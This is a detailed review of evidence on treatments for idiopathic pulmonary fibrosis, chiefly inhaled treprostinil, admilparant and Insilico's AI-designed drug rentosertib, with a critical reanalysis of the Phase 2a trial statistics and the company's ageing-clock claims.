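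The evidence that inhaled treprostinil reduces acute exacerbations is weaker than some accounts suggest. McCrear (2026), in *FDA Accepts Inhaled Treprostinil sNDA for IPF*, lists a lower risk of exacerbation among the significant results of the combined analysis. Neither trial showed a significant difference alone, and under the trials' rules, that result ended formal testing of later outcomes. Bajpai, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, pooled the two trials and found a hazard ratio of 0.52 for exacerbations, but they rated the certainty of that evidence as low because so few patients had an exacerbation.

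Many patients could not keep up the treatment. In TETON-1, 41% stopped treprostinil and 33% stopped placebo, and in TETON-2 the figures were 34% and 25%. Cough was the most common complaint, affecting about half the patients on the drug, which is a serious drawback when cough is already a main symptom of the disease. Only 73% of patients in TETON-1 and 78% in TETON-2 completed the week 52 assessments, so the results depend partly on assumptions about the rest. Bajpai and colleagues therefore had some concerns about both trials, but still rated the evidence on FVC as moderately certain.

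United Therapeutics (2026) announced on 2 September that the FDA had accepted its application to add IPF to the approved uses of nebulised treprostinil. The company expects the review to finish in late April 2027. As of early December 2026, the drug has strong Phase 3 results but is not yet approved for IPF in the United States.

### Admilparant and other drugs in 2026

In October 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb announced Phase 3 results for another drug, admilparant. The pill blocks LPA1, a receptor that helps activate fibroblasts. In the trial, ALOFT-IPF, about 1,255 patients took 60 mg, 120 mg or placebo twice a day for a year. Only the lower dose slowed the loss of FVC significantly.

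A drug that works should usually work at least as well at twice the dose, unless side effects make patients stop taking it. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company released no effect sizes and did not explain how its analysis accounted for testing two doses. The company did say that few patients stopped either dose because of adverse events. *Bristol Myers dips on 'confounding' lung drug results* (Gardner, 2026) quotes an analyst who said the failure of the higher dose "requires further explanation". The two doses may have similar, modest effects, with only one reaching statistical significance by chance. Nobody outside the company can check this until it publishes the numbers.

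Admilparant's safety is also an open question. Two weeks before the results, Gardner (2026), in *Bristol Myers trial revisions shake confidence in new class of fibrosis drugs*, reported a small number of liver problems during testing, including one death. It was unclear whether the drug caused them.

*Four Major Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Advances From 2026* (McCrear, 2026) reviews the year's progress up to late October and names no other Phase 3 successes in IPF. The other drugs it covers are still in Phase 2 or earlier.

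### The trials side by side

| Drug and trial | FVC lost in a year on the drug (mL) | FVC lost on placebo (mL) | Estimated effect (mL) | Stopped because of adverse events: drug / placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirfenidone, ASCEND | 235 | 428 | 193 | 14% / 11% |
| Nintedanib, INPULSIS-1 | 115 | 240 | 125 | 19% / 13% (both trials) |
| Nintedanib, INPULSIS-2 | 114 | 207 | 94 | 19% / 13% (both trials) |
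| Nerandomilast 18 mg, FIBRONEER-IPF | 115 | 184 | 69 | 16% / 13% (full follow-up) |
| Treprostinil, TETON-1 | 43 | 196 | 130 | 21% / 15% |
| Treprostinil, TETON-2 | 50 | 136 | 96 | 17% / 13% |

The table can't be used to rank the drugs because the trials differed too much. The placebo groups in the pirfenidone and nintedanib trials took no antifibrotic, but most placebo patients in the newer trials did, which may leave a new drug less decline to prevent. The trials also handled deaths and missing tests differently, and the TETON figures for each group are medians, while the others are averages or yearly rates. A fair ranking would need trials that compare the drugs directly.

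### Do the drugs lengthen life?

The randomised trials suggest that treatment reduces deaths, but they were too small and too short to be conclusive. In ASCEND, 4% of patients on pirfenidone and 7% on placebo died within a year, a difference that could be due to chance. King and colleagues combined ASCEND with the first year of the two CAPACITY trials, as planned in advance. Among the 1,247 patients, 3.5% of those on pirfenidone and 6.7% of those on placebo died (hazard ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.87). This is the best evidence from randomised trials that any IPF drug prolongs life, but it rests on only 64 deaths, and the difference was smaller and no longer significant when researchers counted all deaths over CAPACITY's longer follow-up.

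In INPULSIS, 5.5% of patients died on nintedanib and 7.8% on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.70 (0.43 to 1.12). In Oldham and colleagues' analysis of nerandomilast, 6.6% of patients died on 18 mg, 9.2% on 9 mg and 10.7% on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.66 (0.41 to 1.08) for the higher dose and 0.95 for the lower dose. In the two TETON trials, 41 of 597 patients died on treprostinil and 56 of 594 on placebo. Bajpai and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio of 0.70 (0.47 to 1.05) and concluded that a survival benefit is not established.

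In trials of four drugs that work in different ways, fewer patients died on the full dose of each drug than on placebo. Any one of these results, except the pooled one for pirfenidone, could be due to chance, but it would be surprising if all of them were. Slowing the loss of FVC therefore probably postpones some deaths. The length of the delay is unknown, because placebo-controlled trials rarely last much more than a year and many patients live for several.

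Results from longer follow-up are often hard to interpret. Tirelli and colleagues describe a study that followed patients from the earlier treprostinil trial, which enrolled people with scarred lungs and high blood pressure in the lung arteries. After that trial ended, patients in the placebo group could take the drug too. During the follow-up study, 29 patients who had started on treprostinil and 33 who had started on placebo died, a difference that was not statistically significant. It became significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients who had switched to the drug, and that adjustment depends on assumptions about how those patients would have fared on placebo.

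Observational studies follow more people for longer, and most find that treated patients live longer. Immortal time bias, described earlier, exaggerates the benefit in many of these studies. Treated patients also tend to be younger and fitter, and to have better access to specialists. *Clinical Effectiveness of Antifibrotic Medications for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Dempsey, Sangaralingham and colleagues, 2019), one of the more careful studies, used American insurance records to match treated patients with similar untreated ones. The treated patients' death rate was about 23% lower, but the difference appeared only in the first two years.

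That result could mean that the drugs lose their effect, that many patients stop taking them, or that the treated patients were healthier at the start in ways that insurance records do not capture. These records contain no FVC measurements, so the researchers could not match patients on remaining lung function. Cohort studies support the idea that antifibrotics help people live longer, but their estimates of how much longer are therefore unreliable.

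### How many patients take them

Trials show what a drug does for people who agree to take it, but many patients outside trials never start. *Adoption of the antifibrotic medications pirfenidone and nintedanib for patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Dempsey, Payne and colleagues, 2021) examined insurance records for about 11,000 Americans from 2014 to 2019. Only about 26% had started either drug, and more than 40% of those later stopped. Some people in such records do not have IPF, so the share of true patients who started treatment was probably higher.

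Uptake was higher in Europe. *Unmet needs in the treatment of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Maher, Molina-Molina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed patient charts from five countries and found that roughly half the patients were not taking an approved antifibrotic. Both studies are several years old and predate nerandomilast, so uptake may be higher now.

People go without treatment for several reasons. Some doctors prefer to wait when the disease looks mild or stable, although INPULSIS placebo patients with nearly normal FVC lost as much of it as the others did. Some patients are diagnosed too late, or live far from a specialist who could confirm the diagnosis. Patients in their late seventies or eighties may have other illnesses that worry them more, or may not want daily nausea or diarrhoea in exchange for a benefit they cannot feel. Cost also stops some people from taking the drugs, particularly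 where insurance covers only part of the price.

The response to nerandomilast suggests that demand for a better-tolerated drug is high. Oldham and colleagues report that FIBRONEER-IPF finished screening patients in about seven months instead of the planned fifteen. Fortier described "a kind of rush" at his clinic to get the drug to patients after its approval.

### Lung transplantation

A transplant is the only treatment that gives a person with IPF working lungs again. Doctors consider it for patients expected to live longer with new lungs than without them. Novara and colleagues call it the only treatment with proven benefits, which understates what the drugs do if "benefits" refers to lung function.

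A lung transplant is not a cure either. Patients must take drugs that suppress the immune system for the rest of their lives, which leaves them open to infections and some cancers, and the body often slowly rejects the new lungs anyway. About half of the people who receive a transplant for IPF die within roughly five years, but the transplant is still a large gain for someone who might otherwise have lived only a year or two.

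Very few patients can have a lung transplant. Surgeons in the United States performed just over 3,000 in 2023 for all diseases, according to the national transplant network. IPF is the underlying cause of about 13,000 deaths a year, so even if every donated lung went to a person with IPF, most patients would still die without a transplant. Age also rules out many patients, because the average patient in Britain is about 75 at diagnosis and many transplant centres seldom accept people much over 70.

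### Do the current drugs do little?

Existing treatment substantially slows the loss of FVC, although descriptions of new treatments sometimes claim that the existing ones do little for patients. In INPULSIS, untreated patients lost about 224 mL a year and treated patients about 114 mL. If those rates stayed constant, an untreated patient would lose a litre of FVC in four and a half years and a treated patient in almost nine. The extra years matter because a litre is a large part of what many people with IPF have left.

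The claim is fairer about how patients feel. In FIBRONEER-IPF, AJMC reports, scores for breathlessness, cough and fatigue did not differ significantly between nerandomilast and placebo. Patients on treprostinil scored about 1.8 points better than those on placebo on a 100-point questionnaire about living with lung disease, but Bajpai and colleagues note that this is below some published thresholds for a change patients would notice. These drugs mostly slow the decline, and patients cannot sense the decline they have avoided, though they easily notice the side effects.

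The drugs also leave three specific needs unmet:

- **They slow the loss of lung function without stopping it.** Even patients who took both nintedanib and 18 mg of nerandomilast lost an average of 119 mL in a year, several times what a healthy older person loses. Treprostinil came closest to a standstill, but the typical patient on it still lost 40 to 50 mL.
- **They do not restore what patients have already lost.** In none of these year-long trials did the average patient on the drug end with a higher FVC than at the start. This is why the short-term gain in FVC after rentosertib's highest dose drew attention.
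- **Many people cannot or do not take them for long.** Between 14% and 21% of patients on each drug stopped because of adverse events in the trials, where staff supported them closely, and insurance records suggest that far more stop in ordinary care.

A new drug could therefore be valuable without reversing any scarring. If it slowed the disease only as much as nintedanib does, but most patients could take it for years alongside an older drug, it would meet part of the need.

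## How is rentosertib meant to work, and is there evidence that it does so in patients?

Rentosertib blocks TNIK, an enzyme that helps pass on several signals that turn lung cells into cells that make scar tissue. In mice, the drug reduced lung scarring about as much as nintedanib did. In patients, some blood proteins linked to scarring fell during treatment, as the theory predicts. But nobody has shown that the drug blocks TNIK in patients' lungs, and it could have caused the same changes by helping the lungs in some other way.

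### What TNIK does

TNIK (TRAF2- and NCK-interacting kinase) is named after two proteins it binds. A kinase is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, which often switches them on or off. Cells use chains of these reactions to carry signals from their surface to the nucleus, where the signals change which genes are active.

The best-understood role of TNIK is in Wnt signalling, which controls growth and repair in many tissues. When a Wnt protein binds to a cell, the protein β-catenin builds up inside, enters the nucleus and joins another protein, TCF4, to switch on a set of genes. *Structural Insight into TNIK Inhibition* explains that TNIK binds to both β-catenin and TCF4 and is essential for this step. The same pathway helps turn fibroblasts into myofibroblasts, according to *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway*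 (Wan, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

TNIK's connection with TGF-β, the central chemical signal in IPF, is less direct. TGF-β binds to receptors on the cell surface, which then add phosphate to the proteins SMAD2 and SMAD3, and these switch on collagen genes. In the main laboratory study of rentosertib, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) reduced the amount of TNIK in lung cancer cells and added TGF-β. Less SMAD2 carried phosphate, so TNIK seems to support this pathway too. *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis* also connects TNIK to JNK and NF-κB, two pathways that respond to stress and inflammation.

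Among the approved drugs, nintedanib blocks receptors at the cell surface and nerandomilast raises cAMP. Rentosertib's target, TNIK, works further inside the cell, where several scarring signals meet, so blocking it might weaken all of them at once. It might also disturb healthy tissue that needs the same signals, such as the gut, where Wnt signalling maintains the stem cells. However, *TNIK inhibition abrogates colorectal cancer stemness* (Masuda, Uno and colleagues, 2016) reports that mice bred without TNIK survive and develop fewer bowel tumours than other mice.

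### How software picked the target

Insilico found TNIK with PandaOmics, its software for ranking possible drug targets. Ren and colleagues gave it measurements of gene activity and other molecular data from tissue from people with IPF. The software combined these with maps of how proteins interact and text from scientific papers, grant applications and trial records, then scored each gene using several algorithms.

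The researchers narrowed the search to kinases that a small molecule could plausibly block and that few people had studied in IPF. TNIK ranked first. As a check, they looked at data from individual lung cells and found that the TNIK gene was more active in myofibroblasts and two other cell types from IPF lungs than in the same cell types from unaffected lungs.

Insilico tested the ranking method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This shows that the software can predict which targets will interest the industry, but because most targets that companies pursue fail, it does not show that the targets lead to drugs that work.

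Insilico Medicine overstates the case when it describes the target and the drug as discovered "entirely using artificial intelligence", since people chose the type of target and the filters, and TNIK was already well known in cancer research. Masuda and colleagues had made a TNIK-blocking pill, NCB-0846, and tested it against bowel cancer in the laboratory. Another group had reported that a TNIK blocker called KY-05009 weakened the effect of TGF-β on lung cancer cells, so some of the evidence linking TNIK to scarring was already published. But Ren and colleagues write that nobody had studied TNIK as a treatment target in IPF, and the software contributed by bringing it to the top of the list.

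### How software designed the molecule

A second program, Chemistry42, designed molecules to fit TNIK. Other researchers had already determined the three-dimensional structure of the enzyme's active part. Ren and colleagues directed the program to the pocket where TNIK holds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. Blocking this pocket is a standard way to disable a kinase, but the pocket is similar across kinases, so a molecule that fits one often fits others. To make the drug more selective, Ren's team also asked for molecules that reached into a neighbouring cavity that varies more between kinases.

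Thirty generative models proposed structures in parallel. The program scored them and shared the scores among the models, which used the scores to propose better structures. The researchers then picked molecules that were new, had suitable properties and looked practical to make, and chemists synthesised them for testing.

Some of the first compounds blocked TNIK strongly but would have made poor pills, because they dissolved badly, broke down quickly in liver extracts, and interfered with the liver enzymes that process many other drugs. Further rounds of design produced rentosertib, which the paper calls INS018_055. Going from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug took about 18 months. Insilico puts the industry average at two and a half to four years, but counts from the start of a project rather than from the choice of target.

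### Does the drug act only on TNIK?

Ren and colleagues tested a high concentration of rentosertib against 430 kinases, then measured its IC50 for the 42 it blocked most. The IC50 is the concentration that halves an enzyme's activity, so a lower number means a stronger effect. TNIK had the lowest IC50, at 31 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre).

Rentosertib also inhibited several other kinases with an IC50 below 1,000 nM, including ALK4, DDR1 and TGFBR1. TGFBR1, also known as ALK5, is one of the receptors for TGF-β. *Cardiovascular complications in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* notes that drugs that block this receptor reduce lung scarring in animals, but regulators have approved none as an antifibrotic. If rentosertib reaches a high enough level in the lungs, part of any benefit could come from blocking TGFBR1.

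Ren and colleagues present the wider activity as an advantage, because these other kinases also promote scarring. Which kinase matters would make no difference to a patient as long as the drug is safe and works, but the wider activity makes it harder to conclude from the drug's effects that TNIK is a good target.

Two experiments separate the effects of targeting TNIK from the drug's other effects. When Ren and colleagues genetically reduced TNIK in lung cancer cells, gene activity changed in much the same way as it did with rentosertib. Wan and colleagues, who work at a naval medical university in Shanghai, not Insilico, injected mice with KY-05009 right after a large dose of radiation to the chest. These mice developed less lung scarring than irradiated mice that received no drug. The result is useful outside support for the target, but the researchers examined only four mice per group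 at each time point. They also gave the drug at the time of injury, so the experiment tested prevention, not treatment of existing scars.

### Results in cells and animals

Ren and colleagues used TGF-β to turn lung fibroblasts from three people with IPF and three healthy donors into myofibroblasts. They tracked the change by measuring a protein in the contractile fibres of myofibroblasts. Rentosertib halved the response at 50 to 79 nM in cells from patients and at 79 to 320 nM in cells from healthy donors. In a separate line of lung fibroblasts, the drug became toxic only at about 84,000 nM, so it was not simply killing the cells.

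The animal experiments used standard models in which researchers injure an organ to make it scar. In the lung models, they use bleomycin, a cancer drug that damages the lungs.

| Model | Rentosertib treatment | Result | Comparison drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse lung, bleomycin | 3, 10 or 30 mg/kg twice a day for two weeks | Scarred area more than 50% smaller at the lowest dose and more than 75% smaller at the others | Nintedanib: no significant difference from rentosertib |
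| Rat lung, bleomycin | Inhaled mist in four strengths, daily for 21 days | FVC better at all strengths; significantly less scarring at the two highest | Pirfenidone: also improved FVC and scarring |
| Mouse kidney, blocked ureter | 3, 10 or 30 mg/kg twice a day | Less collagen staining at all doses; total collagen lower only at the two higher doses | A TGF-β receptor blocker: also reduced scarring |

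The lowest dose did not significantly improve a second measure in the mouse lungs, the severity score for scarring. Low doses of rentosertib and pirfenidone together worked better than either drug alone. That result is relevant to patients who already take an antifibrotic, though it comes from the same mouse model. Rentosertib also reduced inflammation in mice whose lungs the researchers had irritated with a bacterial toxin.

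Most of the paper's authors work for Insilico, and contract laboratories carried out the animal studies for the company, both of which are normal for a new drug. Wan and colleagues used a different drug in their experiment, so it did not repeat any of these results.

### Why animal results are a weak guide

Many treatments have reduced lung scarring in animals and then failed in people. Ren and colleagues write that proposed IPF targets have not led to effective therapies.

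Bleomycin causes a single, severe injury in mice. The lungs become inflamed within days and scarred within weeks, and the scars often heal partly without treatment. IPF develops over years and does not heal. A drug can therefore look effective in mice because it calms the early inflammation or speeds up a recovery that would have happened anyway. Drugs that suppress inflammation did not help people with IPF.

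The rats also began treatment one week after the injury, while scars were still forming, whereas patients usually have years of established scarring by the time of diagnosis.

Many different changes can also protect mice from scarring in the bleomycin model. *Matrix metalloproteinase-10* mentions that mice lacking either of two tissue-remodelling enzymes, MMP-3 or MMP-7, do not develop scarring after bleomycin. If so many interventions protect mice, success in mice does little to identify the few that will help people.

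The comparison drugs show that a drug can work better in these animal models than in patients. Pirfenidone improved FVC in the rats, but patients who take it still lose FVC. Rentosertib performed about as well as nintedanib in the mice, and nintedanib only slows the loss in patients. The animal results were a reasonable basis for testing rentosertib in people, but they gave no particular reason to expect patients' FVC to rise.

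### The first tests in people

Insilico first gave healthy volunteers in Australia a tiny dose into a vein to see how the body handled the drug. A Phase 1 trial in New Zealand then enrolled 78 healthy volunteers. In one part, 40 people took a single dose of 10 to 120 mg or a placebo. In another, 24 people took 30, 60 or 120 mg or a placebo every day for a week. A separate trial in China tested doses of up to 90 mg twice a day for a week.

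The drug reached its highest level in the blood one to two hours after a dose on an empty stomach. After a week of daily doses, the level halved about every 9 to 12 hours, and the drug had not built up in the body. Ren and colleagues report that the side effects were mild, apart from flu-like illnesses, which they judged unrelated to the drug. Most of these illnesses occurred in China during a wave of COVID-19.

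These results justified a trial in patients, but they provide little evidence about long-term safety. In the New Zealand trial, only six people took each daily dose of rentosertib, for a week. A side effect that appears after a month, or only in people who also take nintedanib, would not have shown up.

The trial also measured drug levels in the blood, which make it plausible that rentosertib blocks TNIK in patients. The peak level was 270 nanograms per millilitre after 90 mg and similar after 60 mg. If the molecule has a weight typical of kinase-blocking pills, about 500 grams per mole, that is roughly 500 nM. This is many times the IC50 for TNIK, and high enough that the drug may also affect other kinases. The comparison is loose because blood proteins bind part of most drugs, and because kinases are usually harder to block in living cells than in a test tube.

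### Proteins in patients' blood

The Phase 2a trial compared three doses of rentosertib with placebo over 12 weeks, and FVC rose on average in patients who took 60 mg once a day. Researchers also collected blood during the trial to look for signs of how the drug works.

Insilico reports that the level of COL1A1, a component of the main collagen in scars, fell in all three rentosertib groups, most clearly with 60 mg once a day. Patients with a larger fall tended to have a better change in FVC. IL-10, a protein that calms inflammation, rose in the 60 mg group, and a larger rise also went with a better change in FVC. Tejaswini Kulkarni, a lung specialist whom the company quotes, also points to a fall in MMP10, an enzyme that breaks down the material around cells. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports a fall in FAP, a protein that activated fibroblasts make.

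These changes are encouraging because they are in the direction an antifibrotic should produce, and because the fall in COL1A1 was clearest in the group with the best FVC result. The correlations with FVC cannot validate the biological mechanism of TNIK, although Insilico Medicine stated in its announcement of the trial results that the blood proteins "further validated" it.

Even if rentosertib helped the lungs only by blocking the TGF-β receptor, and TNIK made no difference, patients who responded well would make less collagen and keep more FVC, so the two would still be correlated. The same pattern could appear without any drug effect, because a patient whose disease happens to be less active for three months is likely to have both steadier FVC and lower levels of scarring proteins. Any treatment that made the disease less severe might also lower MMP10. *Matrix metalloproteinase-10* reports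 that people with IPF have more MMP10 in their blood than healthy people, and that higher levels go with lower FVC and shorter survival.

Drugs with other targets have changed similar markers. *JNK inhibition reduces lung remodeling and pulmonary fibrotic systemic markers* (van der Velden, Ye and colleagues, 2016) reports that a drug that blocks JNK lowered markers of fibrosis. That finding fits the TNIK theory, since TNIK activates JNK, but it also means that we cannot tell from a fall in such markers which enzyme a drug has blocked.

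The correlations could also be due to chance. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, the trial's blood analysis covered 2,841 proteins in 42 of the 71 patients. If researchers tested each protein against FVC at the usual 5% threshold, about 140 would appear correlated by chance alone. COL1A1 is less likely than most to be a chance finding, because anyone studying lung scarring would have chosen to look at it in advance.

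Evidence from the lungs themselves would be better, because COL1A1 in the blood can also come from bone and skin. Montesi (2025), in *Dual αvβ6 and αvβ1 Inhibition Over 12 Weeks*, tested another experimental drug, bexotegrast, using a scan with a tracer that sticks to collagen. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the signal from the lungs fell by 20% in 12 weeks. A similar scan could show whether rentosertib reduces collagen in the lungs. To show that it does so through TNIK, researchers would also need to test lung cells from treated patients and measure whether the proteins that TNIK normally acts on carry less phosphate.

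### The ageing-clock study

In September 2026, Insilico published a second analysis of the blood samples in *Nature Biotechnology*, to test whether rentosertib affects ageing. The company had reason to test this because its software had linked TNIK to ageing as well as to scarring, and *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent* had examined how blocking TNIK affects senescent cells. These cells have permanently stopped dividing, and many release inflammatory proteins.

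The study used proteomic ageing clocks, which are models that estimate a person's biological age from the levels of many proteins (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies*). Some clocks are trained to predict how old people are, and others to predict how soon they will die. If a 70-year-old has the protein levels of a typical 75-year-old, the first kind of clock will give an age of 75.

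Insilico applied six aging clocks to samples that the 42 patients gave at the start of the trial and after two, four and twelve weeks. The largest change came at week four in patients who took 30 mg twice a day. The Next Web reports that clocks trained on people's actual age put these patients 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected. The company's summary puts the difference at three to four years, and up to six on some clocks.

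The study made 54 comparisons, across six clocks, three doses and three later time points. In published replies to the reviewers of *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, Insilico's founder, Zhavoronkov (2026), reported that 21 of the 54 were statistically significant. Nine of these were in the group on 30 mg twice a day, seven in the group on 60 mg once a day and five in the group on 30 mg once a day.

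The biophysicist Michael Levitt told The Next Web that the agreement between the clocks convinced him because they share no proteins or training data. One of the journal's reviewers disagreed, noting that the clocks share many proteins and were trained to predict similar outcomes. Six related clocks applied to the same blood samples will tend to agree even when the result is due to chance.

To address this, Insilico shuffled the patients' labels at random many times and counted the significant comparisons each time. The average was 0.15, so at most about one shuffle in 140 could have produced 21 or more, however closely related the clocks are. The difference between the groups is therefore unlikely to be chance, even with only 9 to 11 patients in each, and rentosertib probably did change the patients' blood proteins.

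The meaning of the change is much less clear, because IPF disturbs many of the same proteins as ageing, including those involved in inflammation and metabolism. A drug that treated the disease would make a patient's blood look younger even if it had no effect on ageing. Insilico first argued that the drug's effects on ageing and on the disease were separate, because patients' changes in biological age were only weakly related to their changes in FVC. The reviewer answered that FVC measures only part of a patient's health, so inflammation could improve while FVC stayed the same. Insilico also withdrew an analysis showing that the drug affected many of the proteins the clocks use, after the reviewer pointed out that its reasoning was circular.

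The pattern across doses is also hard to explain. Patients on 60 mg once a day had the best FVC result, but patients who took the same daily amount as two 30 mg doses had the most consistent change on the clocks. Zhavoronkov suggests that peak drug levels may matter, since 60 mg at once produces a peak two to three times as high as 30 mg does. The drug level halves roughly every ten hours, so two smaller doses would also keep it steadier. But Insilico proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, and Zhavoronkov accepts that the difference may be spurious.

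The apparent rejuvenation also shrank between week four and week twelve, although patients were still taking the drug. Zhavoronkov replied that only 5 to 9% of the changes in individual proteins had disappeared by week twelve, and that the clocks may respond poorly to a drug's effects because they were trained on slow changes across a population. That may be right, but it weakens the case for using the clocks to measure the drug's effects.

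The 42 patients may not represent everyone in the trial either, because the analysis included only people who completed it and left out those who stopped early due to side effects. Six of the 42 had serious side effects, two of them on placebo, and excluding all six did not change the overall pattern.

In the final version, Insilico dropped its claims that rentosertib slows ageing in people and presented the work as a demonstration of how to use ageing clocks in a trial. The reviewer who had pressed the point was satisfied, but said Insilico had resolved it "mainly by backtracking on their claims". Zhavoronkov agrees that it will take trials in people without IPF to tell whether the drug slows ageing or only treats the lung disease. Running the same clocks on patients who take nintedanib or pirfenidone would also help. If their blood looked younger too, less disease would be the simpler explanation.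 Insilico looked for data on other antifibrotics but found none it could use.

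## What did the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib find?

In the GENESIS-IPF trial, patients on 60 mg of rentosertib once a day gained an average of 98 mL of FVC in 12 weeks, while patients on placebo lost 20 mL. That is a large difference for such a short time, but the groups were so small that chance could still explain it. A third of the patients on that dose did not finish the 12 weeks, and liver problems were among the main reasons people stopped treatment. A second trial, in the United States, has not yet confirmed or contradicted the result.

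### How the trial worked

Peking Union Medical College Hospital led the trial, which ran at 22 sites in China. Syfrah (2023), a website that republishes entries from the American trial registry, lists the first enrolment in June 2023 and the last patient visit in August 2024. The investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups. One group of 17 took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took rentosertib at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking the drug.

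Patients had to be at least 40 years old and in stable condition, with an FVC of at least 40% of the predicted value and a diffusing capacity between 25% and 80%. The trial excluded smokers who would not stop and anyone with an acute exacerbation in the previous four months. Patients could keep taking nintedanib or pirfenidone if their treatment had been steady for more than eight weeks, and about half took one of these drugs.

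The primary endpoint, the result a trial is mainly designed to measure, was safety, measured as the percentage of patients who had at least one adverse event. FVC was a secondary endpoint. The registry entry lists both absolute and relative changes in FVC, each in litres and as a percentage of the predicted value. All four measures come from the same breathing test, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation.

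### The change in FVC

Insilico Medicine reports that FVC rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6). On average, FVC rose less in the group on 30 mg twice a day and fell slightly in the group on 30 mg once a day.

The interval for the 60 mg group lies entirely above zero, so these patients probably blew out more air at week 12 than at the start. But only the comparison with placebo can show whether the drug caused the increase.

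Insilico's account gives an interval for each group but not for the difference between them. The interval below is an estimate from the published figures, and the investigators did not report it. The difference is 98.4 + 20.3 = 118.7 mL.

The 60 mg interval extends 87.5 mL to each side of its average. In a group of 18, a 95% interval extends about 2.11 standard errors each way, slightly more than the 1.96 used for large groups, so the standard error is about 41.5 mL. The same step gives about 45.2 mL for the placebo group. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

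√(41.5² + 45.2²) ≈ 61.4 mL

With 35 patients across the two groups, the interval extends about 2.03 standard errors, or 125 mL, each way. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from roughly −6 to +243 mL. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

The range includes zero, so by the usual standard the trial did not show that 60 mg of rentosertib works better than placebo. But most of the range is above zero, which weakly favours the drug, and an effect at the top of the range would offset a typical year's decline.

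The trial was too small to settle whether rentosertib works, but Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) tells shareholders that it provided "definitive clinical evidence" of efficacy.

The company also calls the response dose-dependent, meaning that higher doses had larger effects. The order of the groups fits this, which makes the result a little more believable, because one would expect the largest effect at the highest single dose. But two of the groups took the same 60 mg a day and had different results. Higher peak levels in the blood might explain the difference, as Insilico has suggested for the ageing clocks, but so might chance. Testing three doses also makes it more likely that one of them will look good by luck.

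The size of the gain is another reason for caution. If patients on placebo declined as fast as those in INPULSIS, who lost about 79 mL in 12 weeks, a drug that stopped the disease would beat placebo by only about 79 mL. A true difference of 119 mL would mean that patients' lungs had partly recovered. In Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, Zhavoronkov said that the company had not expected such a clear signal after such short treatment, and that an improvement in FVC is very rare in IPF. Either rentosertib does something unusual, perhaps by reducing inflammation that existing drugs don't treat, or chance made the effect look larger than it is.

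### Why the placebo figure changed

When Insilico first announced the results in November 2024, it reported a loss of 62.3 mL on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. That is about three times the 20.3 mL loss Insilico published in June 2025. The gain on 60 mg once a day was 98.4 mL both times, so the difference between the groups shrank from 160.7 to 118.7 mL.

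A single patient probably accounts for the change. Insilico ran an extra analysis without two people, one on placebo and one on 30 mg once a day, whose FVC had differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. FVC does not change that much in a few weeks in stable patients, so at least one of each person's two readings was almost certainly wrong.

If the November figure left out the placebo patient, the other 16 lost an average of 62.3 mL, while all 17 lost an average of 20.3 mL. The missing patient must then have appeared to gain about 650 mL during the trial. This would happen if the patient's starting measurement was more than 600 mL too low and the patient then did the test properly at week 12.

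Leaving out the other patient could explain a second discrepancy. GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*, a trade-press report from November 2024, says that FVC improved at every dose, but the later figure for 30 mg once a day shows no improvement. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic and does not appear in Insilico's announcements.

If the inference is right, the placebo patient's value is so far from the others that it shifts the group's average and makes its interval much wider. Without that patient, the method used above gives a difference of about 161 mL, with an interval of roughly 70 to 250 mL, which excludes zero. Whether the trial counts as statistically positive would then depend on how the analysis handles that one patient.

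Both patients can reasonably be left out, because their two conflicting readings came before treatment began and so the exclusion does not depend on how they fared afterwards. But the cut-off of 600 mL is arbitrary. A patient whose starting measurement was wrong by 400 mL would stay in, and such errors could make the 60 mg group look better as easily as the placebo group. Researchers normally count everyone they randomised, because otherwise they could choose exclusions that favour their drug. Insilico's headline figures in 2025 included everyone, which was the more cautious choice. Measuring FVC several times before treatment and using the average would have been better.

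### Patients who did not finish

Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that 12 of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day completed the treatment, compared with 15 of the 17 on placebo. Any analysis has to make an assumption about the FVC of the patients who left.

Insilico's adjusted analysis combines two methods. The first, analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), compares the groups after allowing for differences between patients at the start, typically in their FVC. This matters in a small trial, where random assignment can easily leave one group with better lung function than another. The second, multiple imputation, replaces each missing measurement with a plausible value based on similar patients. It repeats this many times with different values and combines the results, so the final interval reflects the uncertainty about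 the missing data.

This analysis assumes that the data are "missing at random", meaning that patients who left would have done as well as patients with similar records who stayed. That is doubtful here, since people who stop a drug because it harms their liver no longer benefit from it. If the model gives them the results of patients who kept taking it, it estimates what rentosertib would do if everyone could tolerate it. Doctors also need to know what happens to everyone who starts the drug.

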